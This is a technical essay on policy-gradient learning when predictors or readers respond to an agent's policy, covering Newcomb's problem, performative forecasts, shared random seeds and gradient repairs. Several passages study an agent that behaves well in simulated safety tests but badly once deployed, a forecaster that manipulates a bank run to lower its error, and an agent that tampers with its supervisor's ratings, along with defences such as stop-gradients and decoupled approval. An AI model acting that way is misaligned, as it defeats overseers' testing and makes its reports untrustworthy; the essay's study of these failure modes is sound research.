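Neal also describes a predictor that doesn't simulate anyone. In a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, it forecasts people's choices from something like church membership or library loans and is right 80 per cent of the time. With boxes worth 5 and 10, one-boxers in that town average 8 and two-boxers average 7. But suppose a learning agent joins the town, and the predictor judges it by its group. The forecast doesn't change with the agent's θ, so the missing term is zero and the full gradient is −5 per unit of p. An action-reading predictor with the same accuracy would give a gradient of +1. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine which way a learner ought to move. (Neal likewise recommends taking both boxes in this case, though many one-boxers disagree with him.)

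Including the simulated choices gives the right gradient, but following it doesn't guarantee the best policy. Tewolde and colleagues prove that the policies which pass their causal test at every information set they reach are exactly those that satisfy the standard first-order conditions for a maximum. Local maxima also satisfy these conditions, as do some points that aren't maxima. In one of their examples, a forgetful player can get 5 only by going left at the first choice and right at the second. A player who always goes to the centre gains nothing by changing a single choice, so the gradient there is zero, although choosing left and right with equal probability would earn 1.25 on average. They also show that finding the best policy is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

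Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, built a set of test problems that includes agents facing safety tests in simulation. In their simplest example, an agent gets 10 for behaving badly once deployed and 1 for behaving well. The tester may simulate it up to twice, each time with probability 4/5, and the agent gets nothing if it behaves badly in a test. If g is the probability of good behaviour, expected reward is

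(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²)(10 − 9g)

The first factor is the chance of reaching deployment, and the second is the average reward there. The best value of g is about 0.55, which earns 2.43, compared with 2 for always behaving badly and 1 for always behaving well. But a learner that updates only on its deployed choices gets a gradient only from the second factor, so it learns to behave badly every time. The test affects what a policy-gradient learner learns only if the updates also credit its choices in the test.

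Their experiments covered 61 problems and used the exact gradient, calculated from the whole decision tree. On all eight simulation problems in their main results, the largest with about four million nodes, ordinary gradient ascent reached the same reward as the other gradient-based methods. On the three problems where an exact solver finished, it confirmed that this reward was the highest possible. But they also constructed a problem in which these methods all settle on a policy that can be arbitrarily far below the best.

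### Forecasts that change what they forecast

So far the agent has been the subject of the prediction. An agent whose job is to make predictions faces a related problem when people act on them. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that publishes the probability of a run on a bank. Customers read the forecast and decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI reports x, the actual probability of a run becomes

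f(x) = x − 1.5(x − 0.1)(x − 0.6)(x − 0.9)

A report x is self-consistent, or a fixed point, if f(x) = x, which means it is still accurate after people have reacted to it. Here the fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9.

Suppose the AI is trained to minimise squared error, (y − x)², where y is 1 if there is a run and 0 if there isn't. This is a proper scoring rule, which means that honest reports do best as long as they don't affect the outcome. If the probability of a run is held at some value z, the expected error is (x − z)² + z(1 − z), and its derivative with respect to x is 2(x − z). Setting z = f(x) afterwards gives 2(x − f(x)), which is zero only at a fixed point. But if z changes along with x, the derivative has a second part:

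2(x − f(x)) + f′(x)(1 − 2x)

The second part rewards the AI for making the outcome easier to predict. This part is generally nonzero at a fixed point, so the report with the lowest error is usually inaccurate.

| Report | Actual probability of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

The AI gets its lowest error by announcing that a run is certain, which makes a run very likely. It could have honestly reported a probability of 0.1, and the probability of a run would then have been only 0.1.

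The training method determines which of the two derivatives the AI follows. In ordinary supervised training, the AI publishes x, the programmers record y, and the learner differentiates the squared error with y as a fixed number. This is often called a stop-gradient, after an operation in machine-learning software that leaves a value unchanged but treats its derivative as zero. On average, the learner follows 2(x − f(x)). If it starts below 0.6 it approaches 0.1, and if it starts above 0.6 it approaches 0.9. These two fixed points are stable because f has a slope below 1 at both, while at 0.6 the slope is 1.225. (A self-consistent forecast is the performatively stable one in this setting.)

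A policy-gradient method would instead draw a report at random from a distribution, publish it, and multiply the resulting score by the gradient of the report's log-probability. Customers react to the report the AI draws, just as the action-reading predictor reacts to the sampled action. The estimator therefore credits each report with all its consequences, including any bank run it causes. As Oesterheld and colleagues point out, such a learner optimises its influence as well as its accuracy. It still might not find the best report overall. In the bank example, a learner that starts with low reports and varies them only slightly could settle near 0.03, a second local minimum of the error.

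Leaving out a term costs the agent money in Newcomb's problem. Here it leaves the learner with a worse score than it could get, but it makes the forecasts honest, so the newspaper's readers can rely on them. To see how far the best-scoring report might be from an honest one, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random situations with five possible outcomes, in which the actual probabilities depended linearly on the report. In the 948 runs that finished, the best-scoring report was an average straight-line distance of 0.10 from the probabilities it brought about. No scoring rule can make this distance arbitrarily small in general when there are three or more outcomes. With two outcomes and a known limit on how strongly the report can influence events, some rule can, although the stakes then vary enormously from one probability to another.

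With a stop-gradient, the starting point determines whether the forecast settles at 0.1 or 0.9. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, consider this safer than letting the AI choose the fixed point that gives it the best score, though they think it would be safer still to ask only about things the forecast can't affect. They also warn that an outer layer of training can undo the protection. If developers train many versions with different settings and keep whichever scored best after its forecasts were published, the selection favours versions that influence events, even though no single version's gradient favoured doing so.

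To close that loophole, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a forecaster on a fixed dataset and forbidding developers to use the consequences of its published forecasts to update it or to choose between versions. Developers may later add observed consequences to the data for a future training run, but only as ordinary facts to explain. When several forecasts are self-consistent, separate code that people can audit chooses between them. In the bank example, this code could be set to prefer 0.1. The paper gives a theoretical argument for safety under stated assumptions and doesn't test a finished system.

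### Removing credit on purpose

Independent samples cause the error in Newcomb's problem, but a designer can also use them so that a learner doesn't benefit from its influence. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) considers an agent that learns from a supervisor's ratings and can interfere with them, for example by pressing a button that raises every rating. An ordinary policy-gradient learner will learn to press the button because it gets a higher rating whenever it does.

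In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out the action a, and asks the supervisor to rate the other action, k, which it doesn't carry out. The update multiplies the rating by the score of k alone. Suppose the supervisor rates useful work at 1 and pressing the button at 0, and the button adds 10 to whatever rating comes next. If the agent presses the button with probability u, the average ratings are:

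| Action | Rating when the agent rates what it does | Rating under decoupled approval |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 1 + 10u |
| Press the button | 10 | 10u |
| Advantage of pressing | +9 | −1 |

Under decoupled approval, pressing the button raises the ratings of both actions equally, so the learner gains nothing by making it more likely. More generally, if interference adds an amount C that depends on a but not on k, its average contribution to the update is

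E[C ∇log π_θ(k)] = E[C] · E[∇log π_θ(k)] = 0

The first step uses the independence of the two draws, and the second uses the score's zero mean. The estimator leaves out the effect of θ on C for the same reason that it leaves out the sampling predictor's response. The designer wants the agent to do what the supervisor approves of, and for that purpose the estimator's average of −1 is correct. If the aim were instead to maximise the ratings as received, the omission would be a serious bias, since those ratings rise by 9 per unit of u.

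Uesato and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated 3D environment where agents could tamper with their feedback. Agents trained with standard algorithms tampered, while the decoupled agents avoided it and still did their tasks well. The guarantee for decoupled approval assumes that the supervisor can judge an action's long-term effects and that interference adds the same amount to every rating. Without the second assumption, the guarantee can fail. If pressing the button changed only the rating for pressing the button, from 0 to 10, that rating would average 10u, where u is the probability that the agent presses it, while the rating for work stayed at 1. Once the agent pressed the button more than a tenth of the time, the updates would teach it to press more.

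## Predictors that share the agent's random seed

An agent's random draws come from a generator that starts from the seed, so the seed and θ together determine every action. Let U be the number that the generator supplies for the choice between the boxes, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The agent can then sample its action with a single comparison:

one-box if U < p, otherwise two-box

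Over many seeds, the agent one-boxes with probability p. For any particular seed, p determines its action. If U is 0.37, the agent one-boxes at every p above 0.37 and two-boxes at every p below it.

A language model chooses each token in much the same way. The network gives every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit, which is larger for more probable tokens. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes two common ways to turn logits into a choice. One lays the tokens' probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose interval contains U. The other, the Gumbel-max trick, adds a separate random number to each logit and picks the token with the largest total. These random numbers are drawn from a Gumbel distribution so that each token is picked with its intended probability. Most current software uses Gumbel-max because it runs faster on graphics processors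 (GPUs). With two actions whose logits are θ and 0, Gumbel-max reduces to the earlier comparison U < p. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) points out that all the randomness in the text comes from this added noise, so the model is deterministic once the noise is fixed.

### A predictor that replays the agent

A predictor that has both θ and U can compare U with p before the agent does. It fills the box if U < p, which is exactly when the agent will one-box. The payoffs are therefore the same as with a predictor that reads the sampled action, and the estimator's average is +5 per unit of p, which is the true slope.

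The agent is a deterministic program to this predictor, though it looks random to anyone without the seed. Policy-gradient training finds an optimal policy in the problem just described, since the learner keeps moving towards always one-boxing. But the estimator is unbiased there because the predictor uses θ and U only to work out the action, so the result doesn't necessarily hold for every predictor with access to the weights and the seed.

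Suppose the predictor can't replay the agent perfectly and leaves a safety margin, filling the box only if U is below p − 0.1. For p above 0.1, expected reward is 4 + 5p, so its slope is still +5. At p = 0.15, however, the box is full only a third of the time when the agent one-boxes. The average reward is 3.33 for one-boxing and 5 for two-boxing, so the estimator averages −1.67. A learner that starts between 0.1 and 0.2 will drift towards two-boxing, even though the predictor has the learner's weights and seed.

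The timing of rewards can also matter. Suppose the predictor pays the agent 10 in advance if the agent is going to turn down a later offer of 5. REINFORCE with the whole episode's return credits turning the offer down with 10 and taking it with 5, which gives the correct slope of +5. But actor-critic methods, and many versions of REINFORCE, credit an action only with the rewards that come after it. This is harmless in an ordinary MDP, because earlier rewards can't depend on a later action. Here it leaves out the advance payment, so the estimated slope averages −5.

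### The right seed and an old policy

Now suppose the predictor has the agent's current U but an old copy of its parameters, under which the agent one-boxed with probability c. This outdated predictor fills the box if U < c. A full box is worth 10 whatever the agent does, and two-boxing adds 5, so

J = 10c + 5(1 − p)

The slope is −5, because nothing the learner changes now can affect the box. The estimator doesn't average −5, however:

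| p | c | Average reward for one-boxing | Average reward for two-boxing | Estimator, per unit of p | True slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | +5 | −5 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 10 | 11 | −1 | −5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 6.25 | 5 | +1.25 | −5 |

At p = c = 0.5, the agent and the old copy compare the same number with the same threshold, so the box is full exactly when the agent one-boxes. At p = 0.5 and c = 0.8, the box is full whenever the agent one-boxes and also when U lies between 0.5 and 0.8. The box is therefore full in 60 per cent of the cases in which the agent two-boxes, and two-boxing averages 5 + 6 = 11. At p = 0.8 and c = 0.5, the agent one-boxes whenever U is below 0.8, but the box is full only if U is below 0.5, which happens in 62.5 per cent of the cases in which the agent one-boxes.

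When the predictor draws its own sample, the estimator omits a real influence of θ. When the predictor is outdated, the estimator makes the opposite error by crediting one-boxing with a full box that it did not cause. This can reduce expected reward just as much. If c stays at 0.5, the estimator is positive at every p between 0 and 1, so the learner moves to always one-boxing and its expected reward falls from 7.5 to 5. Always two-boxing would have earned 10. If c is 0.3, the learner settles at p = 0.6 and again earns 5, when it could have earned 8. If c is 0.8, the learner moves towards one-boxing if it starts above p = 0.6 and towards two-boxing if it starts below.

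If someone updates the predictor's copy from time to time, the estimator's +5 is wrong about rewards before the next update but right about rewards after it. Suppose p = c = 0.6, which gives an expected reward of 8. When the learner moves to p = 0.7, expected reward falls to 7.5 because the box is no fuller than before. Once the predictor receives the new parameters, expected reward rises to 8.5. A predictor that lags in the same way but doesn't share the seed produces the opposite sequence, an early gain followed by a loss.

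A predictor may instead use random numbers that have nothing to do with the agent's. Knowing some other program's seed tells it nothing about U, so it does no better than a predictor that draws its own sample. Taking c equal to p at the moment of the update, the four combinations are:

| Predictor's parameters | Predictor's random numbers | Estimator | True slope | Missing term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
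| Current | The agent's | +5 | +5 | 0 |
| Old | The agent's | +5 | −5 | −10 |
| Current | Unrelated | −5 | +5 | +10 |
| Old | Unrelated | −5 | −5 | 0 |

The true slope depends only on whether the predictor's parameters follow the agent's, but the estimator depends only on whether the two share random numbers. The estimator is therefore right in only half of these cases, where both conditions happen to hold or both happen to fail.

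The choice of sampler also matters when the predictor is outdated. Suppose training changes the probabilities of three tokens from 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Given the same random numbers, the old and new policies pick the same token about 87 per cent of the time with Gumbel-max, but only 80 per cent of the time if the sampler lays the probabilities end to end and picks the token where a random number between 0 and 1 falls. Both methods sample each token with the probability the policy assigns it. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) point out in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* that many samplers fit the same probabilities but give different answers about what the model would have written if something had been different. They prefer Gumbel-max because it tends to keep the original token. For example, if there are only two tokens and the chosen one's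 probability rises from 0.6 to 0.7, Gumbel-max will pick it again given the same random numbers.

*Gumbel Machine* (2026) replays noise like this to edit simulated student writing. It records the noise behind a piece, changes the target score in the prompt, and replays the noise to get a version that stays close to the original. A predictor that runs an old copy of the policy also replays the noise, but with different weights instead of a different prompt. Ravfogel and colleagues changed the model itself and found that edits aimed at one trait, such as gender, also altered unrelated completions. An old copy could therefore mispredict choices that the latest training wasn't meant to affect.

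### What an action reveals about the seed

The derivation of the estimator treats the average reward for each action as constant in θ. With an outdated predictor θ has no influence on the box, and yet these averages change with θ, because an action is evidence about U. One-boxing shows that U is below p, and two-boxing shows that it isn't. How much this says about the box depends on where p is:

P(full | one-box) = min(c, p)/p

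P(full | two-box) = max(c − p, 0)/(1 − p)

When p is above c, the box is full in a fraction c/p of the cases in which the agent one-boxes, and never when it two-boxes. Raising p lowers this fraction because it adds cases in which the agent one-boxes and finds the box empty. The derivative of c/p with respect to p is −c/p². Multiplying this by 10, the value of a full box, and by p, the probability of one-boxing, gives a missing term of −10c/p. At p = 0.8 and c = 0.5 the missing term is −6.25, and adding it to the estimator's +1.25 gives the true slope of −5. When p is below c, the same steps give a missing term of −10(1 − c)/(1 − p). At p = 0.5 and c = 0.8 this is −4, and adding it to the estimator's −1 also gives −5.

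Parameter-free dynamics requires that the probabilities of outcomes given the action do not depend on θ. An environment that never responds to θ can still violate this condition. A predictor that replays the agent with its current parameters and the same random seed does respond to θ, but it satisfies the condition because the box is always full when the agent one-boxes and always empty when it two-boxes, for every value of p.

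A confounder is a hidden factor that affects both a choice and its outcome. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, studied confounders in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payouts. In their example, a casino has two slot machines whose lights may or may not be blinking. Which machine a gambler is drawn to depends on whether the gambler is drunk and whether the lights are blinking, and the casino sets the payouts so that this machine is the worse one at that moment. Gamblers who follow their inclinations win 15 per cent of the time. State inspectors who assign gamblers to machines at random find that both machines pay 30 per cent, the legal minimum. Standard bandit algorithms do no better than a coin flip because they compare the machines' averages under random assignment, which are equal. Bareinboim and colleagues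 have the agent notice which machine it is about to choose and treat that as evidence about the payouts, and it wins 45 per cent of the time by choosing the other machine.

With a shared seed, U is a confounder, like drink and blinking lights in the casino. A policy-gradient learner's own randomness usually doesn't confound its estimates because, as with the inspectors' random assignment, nothing else in the world depends on the random draws, but this is no longer true once the predictor can read them.

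An experimenter could restore the protection by overriding the agent's choice with a fresh coin that the predictor can't see. Two-boxing would then yield 5 more than one-boxing on average. That difference is correct for an outdated predictor, but it would mislead a learner facing a predictor with current parameters, because the coin removes the link between action and box without changing p. Records of ordinary behaviour can't distinguish the two predictors either. At c = p, one-boxing always yields 10 and two-boxing always yields 5, whether the predictor sharing the seed is outdated or up to date. Again, only a change of policy can distinguish them. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 increases expected reward from 7.5 to 8 if the predictor is up to date, and lowers it to 7 if c is still 0.5.

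*Causal Gaussian Processes for Robust Treatment Effect Evaluation with Unobserved Confounding* (2026), a paper on confounded bandits, uses records of actions and rewards to calculate a probability distribution over an action's possible effects. When the same records fit several explanations, a distribution shows uncertainty that a single figure would leave out.

### Differentiating with the seed held fixed

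Although θ and U determine the action completely, a pathwise gradient taken with U held fixed can't replace the score for a choice between boxes, because it is zero. The action changes only as p crosses U, and the chance that U exactly equals p is zero. For example, if U is 0.37 and p rises from 0.5 to 0.51, the agent one-boxes before and after, and its reward stays the same.

*Automatic Differentiation of Programs with Discrete Randomness* (Arya, Schauer and colleagues, 2022) explains the failure with a coin that gives 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The coin's average is p, so the slope of the average is 1. If p rises by a small amount ε, the result changes from 0 to 1 for only a fraction ε of the random draws. Differentiating each draw before averaging therefore gives 0 almost every time, and the average of those zeros is 0. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025)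 describes the same problem in simulations of many interacting individuals, where a small change to a parameter leaves almost every run unchanged.

The derivative misses only the jumps. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.51 switches the agent from two-boxing to one-boxing on about ten of 1,000 seeds. If the predictor replays the agent with current parameters, the box also goes from empty to full on those seeds, and each switch raises the reward from 5 to 10. The average reward rises by 0.05, a slope of +5. If the predictor's parameters are outdated, each switch lowers the reward by 5 and the slope is −5. If the predictor has current parameters but its own random numbers, each switch still lowers the reward by 5, but about ten boxes go from empty to full and each adds 10, so the slope is +5. Each slope is correct for its predictor. This comparison needs no score, but it requires running the environment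 twice on the same random numbers and giving the predictor the changed θ wherever it would really have received it.

Such comparisons are noisy when ε is small, because they depend on a few rare jumps. They are far noisier with fresh random numbers for each run, since the variance then grows like 1/ε². The method of Arya and colleagues doesn't require choosing an ε. For each run, it works out which result the run could jump to and how fast the probability of that jump grows with p. With p = 0.6, a coin that came up 0 would jump to 1 at a rate of 1/(1 − p) = 2.5, and a coin that came up 1 wouldn't jump. Zeros occur 40 per cent of the time, so the average is 0.4 × 2.5 = 1, the correct slope. For the total of n such coins, the variance of this estimator grows in proportion to n, compared with n³ for the score-function estimator. But the method needs the program that produces the result, which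 in Newcomb's problem includes the predictor.

### How well a seed reproduces a choice

To replay an agent, a predictor needs to know both the seed and how many random numbers the agent has already used. Chatzi and colleagues note that the same seed doesn't reproduce a language model's choices if the model starts from a text of a different length, so they store the random number generator's state at every token. If the predictor is off by a single draw, its numbers are effectively unrelated to the agent's, and the estimator averages −5.

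Rounding errors cause more trouble. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, which can shift the logits enough to change which token is selected. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a large model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always taking its most probable token, and produced 80 different answers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to server load. A server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests, which users can't see or control, affects the order of the additions. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that the number and type of GPUs also matter. The effects it reports are largest in models that reason at length, where a small difference in an early token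 can change the rest of the reasoning.

Engineers can remove much of this. Thinking Machines Lab wrote versions of the basic operations that add numbers in the same order whatever the load. LMSYS built these into SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, partly so that researchers could repeat reinforcement-learning runs exactly (*Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025). *EigenAI* (2026) reports that every output matched to the last bit in 10,000 runs on two separate machines with the same type of GPU. Between two types of GPU, the logits differed by about one part in ten million.

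Without such measures, a predictor with the right weights and seed predicts well but imperfectly. Karvonen and colleagues measured how often a second computer picks the same token as the first, given the same preceding text. With unaltered copies of three models, the match rate was between 95 and 100 per cent, depending on the model, hardware and software. A copy whose weights had been compressed to 4 bits each still matched 92 or 93 per cent of tokens with the right seed, more than the 76 to 85 per cent that the full weights matched with the wrong seed. The wrong-seed rate was that high only because a language model is often nearly certain of its next token.

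Small mismatch rates add up over a long answer, because a predictor that works in advance can't correct its forecast against the actual text after a mistake. Suppose each token matches with probability 0.98, independently of the others, and any mismatch turns the rest of the forecast into a fresh sample. The chance of replaying the whole answer falls below one half at 35 tokens. With longer answers, the learner would start moving towards two-boxing, as it does against a predictor that reads the action less than half the time, even though the true slope would still be +5. This is close to a worst case, since many mismatches change the wording but not the decision.

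## Ways to put the missing term back

The missing term depends on how the environment's response changes with θ and on what that change is worth to the agent. In Newcomb's problem, the chance of a full box rises by 1 per unit of p and a full box is worth 10, so the term is +10. The agent can usually work out what a response is worth from rewards it already collects, but it can't learn how the response changes with θ from a single policy's data. The known repairs get that information from past deployments, the predictor's code, assumptions about how the predictor learns, or trials of different policies.

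### Estimating the response from past deployments

Izzo and colleagues designed performative gradient descent for supervised learning, but it carries over to a single decision. The learner has to know the general form of the outcome's distribution, though not how θ affects it. In Newcomb's problem the outcome is a full or an empty box, and the only unknown is w, the chance that the box is full. The learner then

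- deploys its current policy and estimates w from how often the box is full;
- compares this with its estimates from earlier deployments, to get the slope of w with respect to θ;
- multiplies the slope by the effect of w on expected reward, which it can estimate by averaging the reward times the derivative of the outcome's log-probability with respect to w;
- adds the result to the ordinary gradient.

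Suppose the box was full 50 per cent of the time at p = 0.5 and is full 60 per cent of the time at p = 0.6. The slope is 0.1/0.1 = 1. At p = 0.6, the agent averages 12 when the box is full and 2 when it is empty. The derivative of the log-probability is 1/0.6 for a full box and −1/0.4 for an empty one, so the average in the third step is

0.6 × 12/0.6 − 0.4 × 2/0.4 = 10

The estimated missing term is +10, and adding the ordinary −5 gives +5.

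The algorithm begins with ordinary gradient steps because it has no earlier deployments to compare. In Newcomb's problem these steps go in the wrong direction, but they supply the variation in p that the method needs. They also have to be large enough, because the estimate of the missing term gets noisier as the gap between the two values of p shrinks. With 1,000 decisions per deployment and a gap of 0.1, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 2.2. With a gap of 0.01 the standard deviation is about 22, and the sign of the total is little better than a guess.

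A more serious limit is that Izzo and colleagues require at least as many past deployments as there are entries in θ, which is infeasible for a network with billions of weights. A designer who knew in advance that the predictor responds only to p could estimate the slope with respect to p alone. Izzo and colleagues formally analyze a model with one parameter and normally distributed data whose mean changes smoothly with θ.

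Slow responses cause a different problem. Suppose w, the chance of a full box, moves only a tenth of the way towards p after each deployment. Comparing successive deployments then gives an immediate slope of 0.1, a missing term of +1 and a total of −4, so the learner keeps lowering p. In *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model*, Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021) extended their method to populations whose behaviour also depends on their state before the deployment. In the box example, w after a deployment is 0.9 times its old value plus 0.1p. A learner that estimates both coefficients can calculate the long-run slope, 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, and recover the total of +5.

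### The performative policy gradient

For tasks with many steps, Basu and colleagues built an algorithm, PePG, from their version of the policy gradient theorem. It collects a batch of trajectories and, at each step, subtracts a critic's estimate from the return that followed. It multiplies the difference by the sum of two scores, one for the action and one for the next state, and then adds the gradient of the reward. The February 2026 revision of their paper still has the error in the theorem's transition term, but the algorithm avoids it by using the sampled return.

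PePG needs the derivatives of the reward and of the transition probabilities with respect to θ. In Newcomb's problem, the average reward for either action rises by 10 per unit of p. If the algorithm has that derivative, it adds 10 to the ordinary gradient of −5 and follows the true gradient.

Basu and colleagues get their derivatives by assuming a family of environments in which the reward for an action is a constant ξ times that action's own parameter, up to a limit, and the transition probabilities have a similar exponential form. Newcomb's problem doesn't fit, because raising the parameter for one-boxing also raises the reward for two-boxing. At p = 0.5, the assumed reward gradient would push both actions' parameters up by the same amount, which leaves the policy unchanged. The ordinary −5 would then determine the direction, and the learner would start moving towards two-boxing, because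 the assumed response is wrong even though the theorem is correct.

According to the paper's abstract, PePG converges to performatively optimal policies, but the theorems are weaker. For the assumed family, a policy with zero gradient may still fall short of the optimum by an amount of order R_max/(1 − γ), where R_max is the largest reward. No policy's value can exceed that amount. With R_max = 1 and γ = 0.9, for example, values lie between −10 and 10, and the lemma allows a shortfall of 10, a bound that every policy with a value of at least 0 already meets.

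Their bound for other smooth environments is better when the response is weak, because its fixed part shrinks to zero as rewards and transitions become less sensitive to the policy. For Newcomb's problem, treated as a single decision, the fixed part is at least 40 while the largest possible shortfall is 5, so the bound is uninformative there.

The main experiment with PePG uses an 8 × 8 grid on which two agents jointly steer one figure towards a goal. The learner proposes each move, and the other agent can accept it or take a penalty to override it. The other agent chooses its policy after seeing the learner's, so the learner's policy changes the environment. Over 1,000 iterations and 20 random seeds, PePG reached a value of about 18, and a version with an entropy bonus reached about 11. Repeated retraining, which aims for a stable policy, stayed near 0. A more elaborate retraining method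 that reuses old data didn't improve much either.

Those figures are hard to interpret. The payoffs listed for the grid are at most 0.55 in magnitude per step, so with γ = 0.9 no policy's value could exceed 5.5. The reported 18 must use some other scale or reward. The plot also has no plain REINFORCE learner, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the added terms rather than from using a policy gradient at all.

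### Differentiating through a known predictor

If the designer has the predictor's code, nobody needs to estimate its response. Schulman, Heess and colleagues' rule for stochastic computation graphs gives a score term for each random quantity that depends directly on θ, and an ordinary derivative for each reward that does. Some predictors require both, as these three show:

| What the predictor puts in the opaque box | Action's score term | Box's score term | Direct derivative | Total per unit of p |
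|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 with probability p, otherwise nothing | −5 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 10p, always | −5 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 + 2p with probability p, otherwise nothing | −5 + 0 | 10 + 2p | 2p | 5 + 4p |

In the first row, θ changes only the chance of a full box. In the second, the predictor is deterministic, so it contributes no score term, but the sum in the box changes with p. In the last row, θ changes both the chance of a full box and the sum in it. Expected reward there is 5(1 − p) + p(10 + 2p), whose slope in p is indeed 5 + 4p.

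Schulman and colleagues showed how to build a surrogate objective, a formula whose derivative is the estimator. Ordinary machine-learning software can differentiate it, so a programmer doesn't have to work out the missing terms by hand. The formula is the sum of the rewards plus, for each random quantity, its log-probability multiplied by the later rewards it affects. The software treats the rewards in these products as constants. For a sampling predictor, this procedure automatically adds the score of the simulated action.

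The result is exact on average only if the graph is complete. If the designer leaves out the arrow from θ to the box, the software returns −5 without warning. The method also requires a differentiable formula for the predictor's probabilities. That is realistic for a simulator someone has written, or for a second neural network that takes θ as input, but not for other drivers.

### Anticipating a counterpart that learns

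Sometimes the predictor is another agent with its own goals, and the learner can use those goals to predict its response. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2018) proposed a method called LOLA in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. An ordinary learner in a two-player game improves its reward against the other player's current parameters, φ, whereas a LOLA learner assumes that the other player is about to take its own gradient step, to φ + Δφ. Since Δφ depends on θ, the learner can differentiate its own reward through that step.

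Suppose a predictor fills the box with probability q and adjusts q to reduce its squared error, ½(q − p)². With a step size of η, its next step is

Δq = η(p − q)

The agent's expected reward is 5 + 10q − 5p. After the predictor's step it is 5 + 10(q + η(p − q)) − 5p, whose slope with respect to p is

10η − 5

LOLA therefore recovers the slope of +5 if η is 1, because the predictor then corrects its whole error in one step. If η is 0.1, anticipating one step only raises the slope to −4, and the learner still moves towards two-boxing. It would have to anticipate seven steps for the slope to turn positive.

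A learner can also assume that the other player always finishes adapting. This is the usual model of a leader-follower game, which economists call a Stackelberg game. If the follower maximises a reward F(θ, φ), then the derivative of F with respect to φ is zero at its best response. Differentiating that condition shows how the best response moves with θ:

dφ/dθ = −(∂²F/∂φ²)⁻¹ ∂²F/∂φ∂θ

This gradient is implicit because the learner can compute it without an explicit formula for the best response. For the predictor above, F is −½(q − p)², so ∂²F/∂q² = −1 and ∂²F/∂q∂p = 1. The best response therefore changes one-for-one with p, and the full gradient is 10 − 5 = +5.

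Both methods need to know the other player's objective, and LOLA also needs that player's learning rule and step size. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate, Foerster and colleagues found that pairs of LOLA learners often learned to reciprocate cooperation, while ordinary policy-gradient learners mostly learned to defect. But each LOLA learner assumes the other is an ordinary learner, so when two LOLA learners play each other, both are wrong about how the other will respond.

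Learning-aware policy gradients need less information. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, treat the whole period during which the other agents learn as one long trajectory. The other agents' changing parameters become part of the environment's hidden state. The learner's actions influence those parameters, which in turn influence later rewards. With this setup, the ordinary score-function estimator can account for that influence without second derivatives or a formula for how the others learn. The learner's policy is a sequence model that can use a long record of past play, and these learners came to cooperate in several social dilemmas.

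In a repeated version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor could fill the box in each round if the agent one-boxed in the previous round. One-boxing then gives up 5 in the current round and adds 10 to the next, so a learner that adds up discounted rewards across rounds has an average gradient of 10γ − 5 per choice. This is positive if γ is above one half and approaches +5 as γ approaches 1. A learner that treats each round as a separate episode has an average gradient of −5.

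Extending the trajectory recovers only the influence that passes through behaviour. It works here because the predictor learns from the learner's actions. If the predictor read θ directly, the learner's past actions wouldn't affect the box, however long the trajectory.

Several learners can also share an environment that responds to all of them. Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games*, study games in which a single function tracks every player's incentives. They show that players following their own ordinary policy gradients get close, at some point in training, to an equilibrium that is stable in the environment it creates. For games without that structure, *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* proves that independent learners can reach local stability whatever the environment's response. These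 convergence results are useful, but reaching a stable policy doesn't make up for the missing term, since the stable policy in Newcomb's problem is always to two-box.

### Value functions that take the policy as input

An ordinary critic estimates how well the current policy does, and has to relearn its estimates whenever the policy changes. A critic that takes the policy as an input can estimate how well many policies would do, and its derivative with respect to that input estimates the full gradient.

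In *Policy Evaluation Networks*, Harb, Schaul and colleagues (2020) trained such a critic on pairs of policies and their returns. A policy's raw weights are an awkward input, so they described each policy by its action probabilities in a set of probe states, which they learned along with the critic. They then improved a policy by following the critic's gradient, without further interaction with the environment, and reached better policies than those in the training data. In *Parameter-Based Value Functions*, Faccio, Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2021) studied critics that take the policy's parameters as input, either alone or with a state or a state and an action.

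In Newcomb's problem, policies with p = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 have average returns of 6, 7.5 and 9. A critic that fits a straight line to these returns learns 5 + 5p, which has a slope of +5. The fit doesn't require a model of the predictor.

If the critic also takes the action as an input, the learner must differentiate it correctly. With Q(a, θ) for the value of action a under parameters θ, the gradient has two parts:

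∇J = Σ_a Q(a, θ) ∇π_θ(a) + Σ_a π_θ(a) ∇Q(a, θ)

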